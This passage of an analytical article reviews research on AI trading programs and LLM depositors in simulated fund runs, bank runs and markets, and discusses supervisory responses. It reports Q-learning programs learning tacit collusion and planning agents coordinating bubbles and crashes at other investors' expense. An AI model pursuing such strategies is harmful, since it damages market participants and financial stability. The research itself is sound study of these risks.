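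Nothing like this could happen in the ECB's redemption game, because the fund investors don't see what happened in the previous round and so can't reward others for staying or punish them for leaving.

### Profits from a learning error

In the noisier version, random orders were roughly as large as the programs' own, and the price no longer showed what the other program had done. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues attribute this to "artificial stupidity", a bias that makes the programs stop placing large orders too soon.

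If noise traders buy at the same time as a program, they push up the price it pays. In the example above, an unexpected noise order of 5 units costs a program 20 if it bought 4 units, but only 15 if it bought 3. Large orders therefore have more variable payoffs. After a bad loss, a program stops placing large orders and so never learns that they are good on average.

This is the hot stove effect, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. They note that it makes the programs act as if they disliked risk. The ECB's investors behaved the same way when the fund could default.

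Their tests support this explanation. When they forced one program to place a larger order, it earned more in that period and the other earned less. Neither program changed its behaviour afterwards, so there was no punishment. More noise also led to higher profits, as expected if the cause was a learning error, whereas it weakened cooperation based on punishment. The weight the programs gave to future profits made little difference, although it should matter a lot if they were limiting their orders to avoid retaliation.

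In an earlier draft by Dou and colleagues, profits from this bias rose with the learning rate, while the speed at which exploration faded had little effect on them. The first finding matches the ECB study, where faster learners started to run sooner. The second suggests that the learning rate may have contributed more to the runs than Anand and colleagues imply, since they put much of the emphasis on limited exploration.

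The bias also appeared at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate in the ECB's main experiments, but a fund investor with this rate would not necessarily run. The trading programs chose between fifteen order sizes, and neighbouring sizes earn similar profits, so a small error can change which one looks best. At fundamentals of 0.80, a fund investor earns 0.60 more on average by staying than by redeeming if everyone else stays, so only a large error can make redeeming look better. The trading programs also had to learn what to do in roughly 3,100 situations. They tried each order size at random about 430 times per situation on average, while the ECB's investors tried staying about 2,000 times at each value of the fundamentals.

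### Market makers without a memory

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, studied Q-learning programs acting as market makers, the dealers who quote prices to clients. A dealer who quotes too generous a price can lose money to any clients who know more about the asset than the dealer does. The ECB economists cite this study as another case in which Q-learning programs depart from the theoretical equilibrium and earn more as a result.

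These market makers don't condition their quotes on past prices, so they can't punish a competitor for undercutting them in the last round. Their extra profit therefore probably comes from the way they learn, as in the noisy market of Dou and colleagues, rather than from the threat of punishment.

### Why the same bias helps traders and hurts investors

The ECB bulletin contrasts collusion, which benefits the programs, with runs, which harm them. This is correct for the final payoffs but less accurate for the individual programs, because in the noisy trading market each program was also making a mistake. The forced trade showed that a program could have earned more by placing larger orders, which it had learned not to do.

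The difference is in how one program's caution affects the others. Suppose both traders in the example are buying 4 units and one cuts its order to 3. Its own profit falls from 16 to 15, but the other trader's rises from 16 to 20. If both make the same mistake, each gains more from the other's caution than it loses from its own.

In the fund, redeeming out of caution hurts every investor. If one investor redeems at fundamentals of 0.80 while everyone else stays, that investor gives up 0.60 on average, and the other 49 together lose another 0.40 because the fund has to sell assets at a discount. These losses add up when all thirty active investors make the same mistake.

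The fund runs are closer to the earlier findings of collusion than their opposite effects on profits suggest. Q-learning programs that learn quickly from volatile payoffs tend to avoid the more volatile choice. This raises profits when each participant benefits from the others' restraint, but lowers them when each depends on the others to take a risk.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say that their programs have no agreement, communication or intent. This objection doesn't apply to the profits, and the word seems defensible where programs punish each other. It fits the noisy market much less well, because neither program there reacts to the other. Dou and colleagues accept that the biased case may not count as collusion in the sense that Calvano and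 colleagues use.

### Two programs attack a currency

The closest earlier test of a run is Yang's experiment with a currency attack. Two Q-learning speculators each decide whether to bet against a government's fixed exchange rate. Attacking costs 18. A successful attack pays θ, which here is the pressure on the currency, and a failed one pays nothing. Not attacking always pays 0. When θ is between 0 and 100, the attack succeeds only if both speculators join in.

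In the simplest version, θ was fixed within each session and the programs learned the value of attacking from their payoffs. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The programs almost never attacked together when θ was well below 36, and almost always did when it was well above 36.

A speculator who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not breaks even at 36, since half of 36 equals the cost of 18. When there was no default risk, the fund investors also switched at about the point this belief predicts. Q-learning programs therefore chose between two equilibria in the same way in both experiments, even though the games and numbers of players differed. But exploration faded at nearly the same speed in both, so they don't show whether another training schedule would give the same result.

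Yang then raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the rate used in the ECB's main experiments. The programs became more cautious and attacked only when θ was above roughly 40. The hot stove effect could explain this. At θ = 38, a speculator facing a partner who chooses at random gains 20 half the time and loses 18 the other half. The average gain is only 1, so a few failures in a row can make attacking look like a bad choice.

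The fund investors learned just as fast but didn't show this extra caution in the first experiment, probably because each faced 29 others, whose random choices largely cancel out. Early in training, at fundamentals of 0.575, the payoff from staying averages 1.03 and typically varies by only about 0.03. In Yang's game, each player faces only one other, whose choice makes payoffs vary widely even though nothing defaults.

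When Yang made exploration fade so quickly that a program could expect only about ten random choices in total, the speculators almost never attacked together. They soon learned that not attacking pays zero, and rarely tried attacking again. Yang concludes that programs with unlimited free training would become more willing to attack.

Since attacking corresponds to staying in the fund, Yang's result suggests that better-trained investors would run less. This is more hopeful than the ECB economists' view that slower learning only delays a run, although Yang didn't include anything like default risk. The result also means that the same caution can harm financial stability by emptying a sound fund or help it by protecting a currency from speculators.

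Yang's Q-learning speculators, however, sometimes attacked more readily than theory predicts when they had precise private signals about θ. In some cases they attacked so readily that they lost money on average, and each could have done better by waiting for a stronger signal. By contrast, the ECB's investors stayed close to theory when signals were precise and there was no default risk, and they redeemed too much in the other conditions.

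A signal that both speculators could see made their behaviour less predictable than private signals did, because the point at which they started to attack varied more between sessions. In the laboratory experiments of Heinemann and colleagues, by contrast, a shared signal made it easier for people to coordinate. The ECB study did not test the equivalent for a fund, a noisy public report that every investor reads.

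Yang also reports that the programs are vulnerable to irrelevant news. When both saw the same random number, they attacked whatever it was, which looks more like ignoring the news than reacting to it. The average value of θ was 50 and an attack cost 18, so two speculators who knew nothing else would profit on average by always attacking. When they saw separate random numbers, some speculators attacked when their number was low and held back when it was high. This result is more worrying, because investors who learn to react to noise could leave a fund for no reason, which would be a different cause of runs from the hot stove effect.

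### How the algorithm's design changes the result

Small design choices changed how the algorithms behaved in these experiments. Removing one piece of memory ended the punishment in the trading market, and a higher learning rate made Yang's speculators more cautious. Other features could affect the fund even more.

Learning programs differ in which Q-values they update. The ECB study's AI investors update only the Q-value of the choice they made. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) also considers programs that update the Q-values of every choice after each round. Such a program must work out what its other choices would have earned, so it needs to know how the market produces payoffs. Dou and colleagues avoid this method because a program with a wrong model of the market would learn the wrong lessons.

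In the fund, an investor who updated its estimates for both choices would learn what staying would have paid in every round, not just in the rare rounds when it stayed at random. After a streak of defaults at fundamentals of 0.80, two successes in a row could start bringing investors back, so a run on such a sound fund would probably be short.

The behavior of more modern algorithms is harder to predict. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, which lets a program apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The ECB economists cite Cont and Xiong (2024) as evidence that such programs can also learn to collude, so a more advanced method is not enough on its own to restore competition.

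Replacing the table with a neural network could make investors more or less likely to stay in the fund. A table treats fundamentals of 0.95 and 0.85 as unrelated, whereas with a network, good experience at 0.95 might encourage an investor to stay at 0.85. But defaults at 0.70 might also make the investor wary of sounder funds. Testing this would require repeating the default experiment with a network in place of the table, while keeping the payoffs and the amount of exploration the same.

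In slides for an ECB conference, Goldstein (2026) describes a different danger, found in newer work with Dou and Ji. Trading programs that planned over several periods learned to buy together, which created a price bubble, and then to sell together, which caused a sudden reversal like a crash. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* likewise reports that programs with planning modules learned such strategies without communicating.

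The simpler programs in a noisy market traded too timidly, whereas these programs traded aggressively. Both increased their profits at other people's expense, but the aggressive ones also made prices more volatile. So AI investors can be dangerous when they are aggressive, not only when they are too cautious, as in the ECB study. Planning couldn't have made a difference in the ECB's game, because no round affects the next. If investors could redeem on any of several days, a program might learn to redeem just before it expected the others to.

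It may also matter that every program in both the ECB study and the main trading experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say in their earlier draft that this similarity helps collusion but isn't essential. They suggest that traders might even prefer to keep simple, biased algorithms, because if one trader adopted a better algorithm, the others would have to follow, and competition would eliminate the extra profits.

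Such restraint may not last, because the first trader to upgrade could profit until the others caught up. But fund investors don't have even this reason to keep a biased algorithm. Above the no-redemption bound, each would earn more on average by staying invested, and more still if the others also used better algorithms.

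## Bank-run simulations with other language models

Each LLM investor in the ECB study chose once, without seeing what the others had done. Other researchers have let language models choose repeatedly and see withdrawals from a bank, and most of the banks in those experiments failed.

The main example is *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, which Zhenhao Fu, Ruipeng Xu and Qibing Ren of Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in September 2026. Their test framework, FRAIL, includes a bank-run game in which fifteen depositors, all running on the same language model, share one bank for up to twelve rounds. Fu and colleagues tested seven models and ran five episodes of the game with each.

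### How the simulated bank fails

Each depositor has about one unit in the bank. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying until the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank starts with 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets. The long-term assets grow by 13.1 percent if the bank keeps them, but fetch only 0.85 per unit if it sells them early.

Once its cash is gone, the bank must sell assets to pay withdrawals. To raise 1 in cash, it gives up assets that would have been worth 1.33 at the end, while its debt to depositors falls by only 1.114. The bank fails when its assets no longer cover its debts, which happens once withdrawals pass 8.48 units. If all deposits are equal, it survives the eighth withdrawal and fails at the ninth. The six remaining depositors then share the proceeds of a quick sale, about 0.82 each.

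A depositor who stays therefore gains 0.11 if the bank survives and loses about 0.18 if it fails. A depositor who could decide only once should leave if they put the chance of failure above roughly 39 percent.

Under the prompt, depositors can either withdraw their whole deposit or keep it in the bank, and withdrawals are final. The bank pays out at most 3.75 units per round and drops any requests beyond that, so a run takes at least three rounds. Depositors can't talk to each other, but in every round they see the bank's cash and assets and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round.

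### Most models lost the bank

The bank failed in 27 of 35 episodes, or 77 percent. It failed in all five episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, in four of five with Qwen3.8 Flash, and in three of five with MiniMax-M3. It never failed with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash.

Five episodes per model is a small sample. Fu and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval for the true survival rate of 0 to 43 percent for a model that always failed, and 57 to 100 percent for DeepSeek. The gap between DeepSeek and the four worst models is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the others is uncertain.

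The ECB economists also used a DeepSeek model, but the two studies don't establish that DeepSeek models are less prone to runs than other models. The ECB study used R1-0528, which is older than the model Fu and colleagues tested. Fu and colleagues also ran theirs at low reasoning effort, because at high effort its reasoning often failed to finish within the length limit.

The newer model also did badly in a second FRAIL game, about a company that has to keep renewing its loans. Eight lenders hold loans that fall due in four waves, and each decides whether to renew or demand repayment. Most of the company's assets pay out late, and selling them early brings in only 70 percent of face value. Across all models, the company defaulted in 83 percent of episodes, usually before its first assets had paid out. With DeepSeek lenders, it defaulted five times out of five. Claude Sonnet 5 never saved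 the bank but saved the company three times, so a model's results in one kind of run may not carry over to another.

### Small probabilities add up

The failures may be partly due to how FRAIL collects decisions. Each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, and the software uses that probability to draw the actual choice at random. Fu and colleagues chose this method partly because it shows how worried each depositor is, which a yes-or-no answer would hide.

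But the software draws again in every round, and withdrawals are final. Suppose all fifteen depositors report the same probability in each of the twelve rounds, whatever happens to the bank:

| Probability reported each round | Average number gone after twelve rounds | Chance that nine or more leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20% |
| 10% | 10.8 | 90% |
| 20% | 14.0 | Over 99.9% |

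If every depositor reports a 5 percent chance of leaving in each of twelve rounds, each has a 46 percent chance of leaving at some point and the bank has a one in five chance of failing, even though a single answer of 5 percent sounds like a decision to stay. A model's answers may not account for this, especially since the prompt doesn't give the number of rounds. In one of the episodes with agreements to stay, a Claude depositor described the bank as stable and still reported 5 percent.

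The random draws can't explain all the failures, though. Without any agreements, the average reported probability rose towards 53 percent, so many depositors were clearly inclined to withdraw. Fu and colleagues also reran the game with four of the models and a stronger bank, which had more cash and better-paying assets. By the same calculation as before, this bank could survive eleven withdrawals, but it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes. If every depositor had reported 5 percent throughout, the random draws would have produced twelve or more withdrawals in fewer than one in a hundred episodes.

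The random draws may matter most in the first rounds, because a few chance withdrawals then weaken the bank and everyone can see them. Fu and colleagues mention a possible robustness check in which depositors choose directly whether to withdraw. That check would show how many of the runs start this way.

### Other differences from the ECB experiment

Unlike the ECB's investors, FRAIL's depositors see the previous round's withdrawals, and their prompt includes a reminder that heavy redemptions "may indicate elevated risk". A model that acts on this reminder will withdraw more after others do, which gives the rest a stronger reason to withdraw too.

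Such a reaction could come from sound reasoning or from extending a trend. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation* (2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. In a global game, where players get private signals, the equilibrium choice depends only on current conditions. If a model's choice changes with the history while current conditions stay the same, the model must be extrapolating. This test doesn't work on FRAIL's bank, because past withdrawals weaken the bank.

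The size of the rewards also matters. If everyone stays in FRAIL's bank, each depositor earns 11.4 percent more than by leaving. In the ECB game, staying pays that much when fundamentals are about 0.56, near the bottom of the range where theory allows both outcomes. The ECB's LLM investors disagreed there too. FRAIL has no equivalent of the sound funds that the ECB's LLM investors never left, so the two results conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures.

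The outcomes are also on different scales. The ECB study reports the share of investors who redeem, whereas FRAIL mainly reports whether the bank survives. If eight of fifteen depositors leave, the bank survives, and if nine leave, it fails. On average across the seven models, 54 percent of deposits left the bank, close to the 57 percent at which it fails. A moderate change in behaviour could therefore produce a large change in the failure rate. (An episode ends when the bank fails, so the share who wanted to leave was probably higher.)

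Finally, the ECB prompt instructed the model to maximise its return, whereas FRAIL's prompt tells it that it is "simulating the behavior of a single depositor". A model could reasonably take this as a request to act like a nervous bank customer, even if it would choose differently as an investor.

Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time. The simplest test would keep the ECB prompt and its one-word answer but let investors redeem over several rounds and see the previous round's redemptions. If R1 then redeemed from sound funds, the cause would be the repeated, visible choices. If it didn't, the choice of model, the random draws or the wording of FRAIL's prompt would be more likely explanations.

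### Promises to stay

Fu and colleagues also tried three schemes that let depositors commit to staying. All of them are voluntary.

In the first, the bank offers selected depositors a bonus for keeping their money in for a set time. Anyone who accepts can't back out, and the bank pays the bonus only if it survives. In the second, the bank asks depositors to sign an agreement to stay but pays them nothing. Signers can leave after giving one round's notice, and they see how much money the agreement covers. In the third, depositors form a coalition without the bank. Members can see each other's balances and can vote to tell outsiders how much the coalition holds. Leaving takes three rounds, and members who leave can't rejoin.

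The table shows how many times out of five the bank survived:

| Model | No scheme | Bonuses | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Failure rate, all models | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |

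Coalitions worked best overall, and all nine failures under coalitions came from the two GPT models. In the loan game, though, the unpaid agreement worked better than the coalition.

Bonuses helped the bank least, partly because they add to its debts. If it promised bonuses worth 0.50 in total, it would fail after about 6.2 units of withdrawals instead of 8.48. Fu and colleagues find that the bank used its offers sparingly, so fewer depositors committed.

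The researchers conclude that early commitments work by building confidence. When more than 45 percent of the money was committed within the first three rounds, 82 percent of episodes succeeded, compared with 37 percent when at most 10 percent was committed.

Much of this effect may follow from the bank's failure threshold. The bank fails only if depositors withdraw more than 8.48 of its 15 units. If it has promised no bonuses and 6.52 units can't be withdrawn, it is safe whatever the other depositors do. Those units are about 43 percent of deposits, just below the 45 percent in the comparison. Coalitions committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone.

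Depositors outside the coalition don't seem to have been very confident either. Their reported probability of withdrawing stayed near 20 percent per round, far below the 53 percent without a scheme, but at that rate more than nine in ten would leave within twelve rounds. Joining may reflect confidence, but once enough depositors have joined, the restriction on their withdrawals protects the bank by itself.

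Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes combine a binding contract with more up-to-date information, and they leave testing the two effects separately to future work. Researchers could do this by showing depositors the same information about who intends to stay, without making anyone's promise binding.

### Language models in place of human depositors

Other researchers use language models to imitate people. Sophia Kazinnik, later one of the ECB study's four economists, made an early attempt in *Bank Run, Interrupted* (2024). Kazinnik gave a language model different demographic profiles and asked how a person with each profile would respond to a bank run. The simulated withdrawals varied across demographic groups in ways that matched existing studies of real people.

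In the journal version of *Bank Run, Interrupted*, customers simulated by a language model saw a panicky viral post, and some also received a message from the bank. Direct, personal messages that gave strong reassurance and explicitly said the bank would survive made customers much less likely to say they would withdraw. Kazinnik then used these answers as the initial reactions in a separate model of how withdrawals spread from one customer to the next. Unlike the depositors in FRAIL, these customers did not play against each other.

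*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) went further by letting simulated depositors read each other's posts. It simulated three banks based on the crisis of March 2023. Two represent Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, and First Republic, another US bank. SVB lost about 24 percent of its deposits on 9 March, and regulators closed it the next day. First Republic failed on 1 May. The third represents a typical regional lender that survived.

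Each bank has 50 depositors, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The simulation has 50 rounds, which represent about eight days. In each round, a depositor sees the bank's finances, an estimate of its default risk, the last round's withdrawals and posts from other depositors. The depositor then decides whether to withdraw and may write a post. Rajan and Ruaño used Twitter data from the crisis to shape the network. Some depositors have accounts at two of the banks.

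In the detailed LLM run, the simulated SVB failed after losing 30 percent of its deposits. First Republic failed after losing 40 percent, although it started in better condition. The regional bank lost 6 percent and survived. The withdrawal rate was 81.3 percent for depositors whose savings exceeded the US deposit insurance limit and 34.5 percent for insured depositors.

These last two rates may measure attempts to withdraw, since each bank processes withdrawals of at most 10 percent of its initial deposits per round and drops the rest. They can't be the shares of depositors who got their money out, because most customers at SVB and First Republic were uninsured and neither bank lost more than 40 percent of its deposits.

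The gap between insured and uninsured depositors makes sense, because the uninsured have more to lose. The rate for insured depositors is more surprising, because at about a third it suggests that insurance only weakened the reason to run. Rajan and Ruaño, however, see the rate as consistent with insurance removing that reason.

### How much of the SVB run was built in

The banks failed in the same order as in the real crisis, but much of that match comes from the simulation's design. Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of SVB's decline, including a sudden jump in its default risk. They also counted SVB as failed once it had lost 25 percent of its deposits, and First Republic once it had lost 35 percent. They told the model that it was simulating a depositor "during a possible bank run", and that depositors are more likely to withdraw if default risk is high, neighbours are worried or many people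 have just left. A model that follows these instructions will produce a run when those conditions appear.

The spread to First Republic tells us more, because Rajan and Ruaño could switch the links between the banks on and off. They ran each combination 20 times:

| Links switched on | How often First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Social network only | 5% |
| News spreading between banks only | 5% |
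| Shared depositors only | 20% |
| Shared depositors and social network | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Shared depositors and a social network together did much more damage than their separate effects would lead one to expect. A customer who panics at one bank also withdraws from the other, and the network then spreads the panic. Rajan and Ruaño got much the same pattern, with slightly fewer withdrawals, when they replaced the LLM depositors with ones that followed a simple formula, so this result isn't evidence about language models in particular.

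They also compared GPT-4.1 mini with people in a laboratory experiment where participants chose between a fragile bank with a higher return and a safer one. As the first bank became more fragile, the model moved towards the safer one, as people did, but its choices varied less than theirs. This supports using the model to predict the direction in which people's choices would shift, but it is only one experiment, and we can't use it to estimate how many depositors would run in a real crisis.

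### Traders who ignored the crowd

An experiment by two economists in the US Federal Reserve System seems to show the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd, meaning that they ignore their own information and copy other traders. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London, so they could compare the models directly with people.

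In the simpler version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a white or a blue signal. White means the asset is worth 100 with 70 percent probability, and blue means it is worth 0 with the same probability. Traders also see the current price and all earlier trades. They say in advance, for each colour, whether they would buy, sell or do nothing. The price adjusts after every trade and already reflects what earlier traders knew, so the best choice is always to buy on white and sell on blue.

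In the second version, the asset's value has only a 15 percent chance of having changed from 50. Traders with a signal know that it has changed, but the dealer who sets the price doesn't, so the price reacts too little to each trade. Copying earlier traders can then be profitable.

Hansen and Lee (2026) give these detailed results in later slides. The LLM figures are averages over four models: two versions of Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

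| Share of decisions | People, simple version | LLMs, simple version | People, second version | LLMs, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal fully | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Copied the majority | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Went against the majority whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The models never copied the majority in either version. In the second, copying would have been the most profitable choice in about 37 percent of their decisions. In one case, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 used only its signal to value the asset, at 70 if the signal was white and 30 if it was blue. With the earlier trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

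When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the best decision, the models copied the majority in 47 percent of decisions, and their average profit rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Profits also became much more variable. Banks and funds would probably give their trading models similar guidance, so those models may herd in practice even though the models without guidance did not.

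The models could also make elementary mistakes. When green stood for good news and red for bad, they followed their signals fully 99 percent of the time. When the colours were swapped, that share fell to 51 percent, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good news. This is another reason to expect the wording of a prompt to affect a simulated run.

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But their result is little evidence about runs, because herding and running have different causes. Other people's trades matter in their market because they contain information, while withdrawals from a fund or a bank also reduce what is left for those who stay. So an investor who fully trusts their own information about a bank may still have good reason to withdraw when others do.

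### When language models do follow others

Language models sometimes follow the crowd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Thirteen language models replaced the people. Each simulated listener picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, listeners could see how many recommendations each song already had.

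All thirteen models moved away from their independent choices when they saw these counts. On a standard measure, the models' average shift was about nine times as large as people's when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices showed no consistent correction.

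People in the original study listened to real recordings and could try as many songs as they liked, so the models can only be roughly compared with them. Comparisons among the models are more reliable, and those that reason before answering followed the crowd less. When the most popular songs came first, R1, the model family in the ECB study, shifted less than any of the eight non-reasoning models. But reasoning does not guarantee stability, since all seven models in FRAIL reasoned before answering.

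The difference in tasks may explain why models followed the crowd in one experiment and ignored it in the other. Hansen and Lee's traders could calculate an expected value from their signal and compare it with the price. No calculation shows whether a song is good, so the counts were one of the few clues available. A bank run falls between the two, because a depositor can work out what the bank will pay if others stay, but not whether they will stay. The last round's withdrawals are the obvious clue to that. This could explain why FRAIL's depositors reacted to each other, although they also differed from the traders in other ways.

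Experiments with simulated asset markets have also produced conflicting results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models mostly traded close to an asset's fundamental value and seldom produced the booms and busts common among human traders. But the LLM traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) showed many of the behavioural patterns seen in human investors. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which puts six traders in a market for fifty periods, finds that behaviour varies widely between models.

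### Comparing the designs

The ECB result doesn't show that language models in general avoid runs. FRAIL's depositors ran on a bank that would have paid all of them in full, and most of the models it tested are newer than the one in the ECB study. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the models or the rules of the game matter more, but DeepSeek's opposite results in FRAIL's two main games suggest that the rules matter a lot.

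| Experiment | Models | What each agent sees of the others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB study, exact information | DeepSeek R1 | Nothing; one choice | Split where theory allows two outcomes, no runs on sound funds |
| Fu and colleagues, bank run | Seven models from 2026 | Last round's withdrawals; up to 12 rounds | Bank failed in 77% of episodes, 26% with coalitions |
| Rajan and Ruaño | GPT-4.1 mini | Last round's withdrawals and posts; 50 rounds | Two of three banks failed |
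| Hansen and Lee | Four models | Price and all earlier trades; 8 rounds | No copying of the majority, until guided towards the best decision |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Thirteen models | Running count of recommendations; one turn each | Followed the crowd, mostly more than people did |

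## What the results mean for funds, banks and supervisors

Programs that learn from data probably account for much less of share trading than the 60 to 70 percent that the ECB bulletin attributes to machine learning, so investors like those in the ECB study may not be common yet. Anand and colleagues take the figure from *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a 2025 report by Thierry Foucault and three other economists. But 60 to 70 percent is also a common estimate for all algorithmic trading, which includes programs that only split a large order into smaller ones by a fixed rule.

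### How financial firms use AI today

Central bankers describe a more modest role for AI. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in *AI and Central Banking* (2025) that financial firms mostly used it to search and classify text and to deal with customers, but that they were also investing heavily in experiments with credit decisions, fraud detection and trading. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly let autonomous AI handle lower-risk tasks such as research. In November 2026 Barr said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

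Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). ECB president Christine Lagarde said in *Where AI risks meet* (2026), a speech the ECB published on 1 October, that most current uses involve limited autonomy, but that AI agents are starting to get more discretion, for example over trading strategies.

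None of these accounts describes anything like the study's Q-learning investor, and a real investor could hardly train the way it did. Most mutual funds process redemptions once a day, about 250 times a year, so half a million training decisions would take 2,000 years. A firm would have to train the program in a simulation and would probably use a neural network instead of a table.

The all-or-nothing payoff is also unusual for a fund. A fund with hundreds of bonds may lose a quarter of its value in a terrible year, but it almost never loses everything. When Anand and colleagues let investors who stayed recover 0.75 after a default, the Q-learning investors stopped leaving funds above the no-redemption bound. The runs on very sound funds are therefore a better warning about investments that can fail outright than about funds. Such investments include uninsured deposits at a weak bank and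 stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value), which the bulletin also mentions.

The LLM investors are closer to current practice, since people already ask chatbots for financial advice. The main difference is that a person usually still makes the decision. Breeden says consumers have so far mainly used AI agents for recommendations when they shop and pay, though companies are working to automate the final step. Some investors can already let an agent trade for them, since the broker Robinhood has launched agentic trading, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

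### What supervisors could ask firms

Anand and colleagues conclude that the type of AI is itself a source of financial instability. If so, supervisors have a reason to ask firms which types they use and how they train them.

But supervisors would learn little from the type of program alone. Under default risk, the fast Q-learning programs left a sound fund and the slowest stayed. A useful report would have to include the program's learning rate, how much it explores, whether it keeps learning once it handles real money, and whether it has data on what its other choices would have earned.

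Even with all this information, a supervisor could struggle to predict what the program would do, because that also depends on the other investors. Testing the program directly would probably be more useful. A supervisor could give it a series of losses on a sound fund, then record whether it sells and how long it takes to reinvest. This test would work for any type of AI, and the firm wouldn't have to reveal its code.

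Testing programs one at a time would still not show how they behave together. Breeden says the Bank of England is experimenting with simulations to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. Its partners are the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The simulated bank runs of Fu and colleagues suggest that supervisors should test many models and several kinds of crisis, since one model always saved the bank in one game but never saved the company in another.

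The bulletin also says that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI. Finding this out is easier for a bank than for a fund manager. Many people hold fund shares through a bank or an online platform, so the manager sees one large account rather than the people or programs behind it. Managers could look for unusual clusters of redemption orders, but these would appear only after investors had started to leave.

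### Educating investors

Anand and colleagues also want retail investors to understand the AI tools they use. They suggest that regulators add technological competence to the client questionnaires required under the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), the EU's main law on investment services. These questionnaires already cover a client's finances, investment goals, knowledge and risk tolerance.

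Many of the relevant investors would never see the new questions. A customer who buys an ordinary mutual fund without advice usually doesn't have to complete a questionnaire. Firms can also generally presume that professional investors, who are the most likely to train their own learning programs, have the necessary knowledge.

Better knowledge would not solve the coordination problem either. Someone who understands language models perfectly still can't tell whether other people's models will advise redeeming. The LLM investors disagreed even though they calculated the payoffs well.

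Education could help more with the LLM investors' disregard for risk. A client who knows that a model may base its decisions only on the average return can tell it how much they can afford to lose.

### Why a trading halt doesn't stop redemptions

Last, the bulletin proposes tools such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall sharply. US exchanges, for example, normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. Breeden raises the possibility of similar guardrails, including "kill switches", in case faulty AI models cause a market meltdown.

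These measures could slow down programs that trade on an exchange. But mutual fund investors send their redemption orders to the fund, and they can do so while the exchange is closed. A long halt could make matters worse, because the fund couldn't sell its holdings to raise cash, and without current prices the manager might not know how much to pay investors who redeem.

Exchange-traded funds are different because their investors mostly sell shares to each other. A halt stops those sales, but the sales don't force the fund to sell assets, so they don't impose the cost that drives the runs in the study.

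The closest equivalent for a mutual fund is to suspend redemptions, much as Diamond and Dybvig proposed for banks. This prevents forced sales but also keeps people from money they need. It may not change what AI investors do afterwards. A Q-learning investor that learned nothing during the suspension would redeem as soon as the fund reopened, and LLM investors with the same prompt would probably give the same mix of answers. The pause is useful if someone acts during it, for example if the manager publishes new information about the fund or a person checks why a program tried to redeem.

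### Charging investors for leaving

Other tools deal more directly with the cost that redemptions impose on remaining investors. With swing pricing, the fund lowers its share price on days of heavy redemptions, so that investors who leave pay the cost of the asset sales they cause.

The ECB study didn't include swing pricing, but its payoff formula shows what the tool should do. The fund gives up assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash. If it paid redeemers only 0.80, each redemption would use up exactly one share's worth of assets, and the others would lose nothing. The table shows the effect on the two bounds if the fund always applied the lower price:

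| What a redeemer gets | Redeeming is best below | Staying is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

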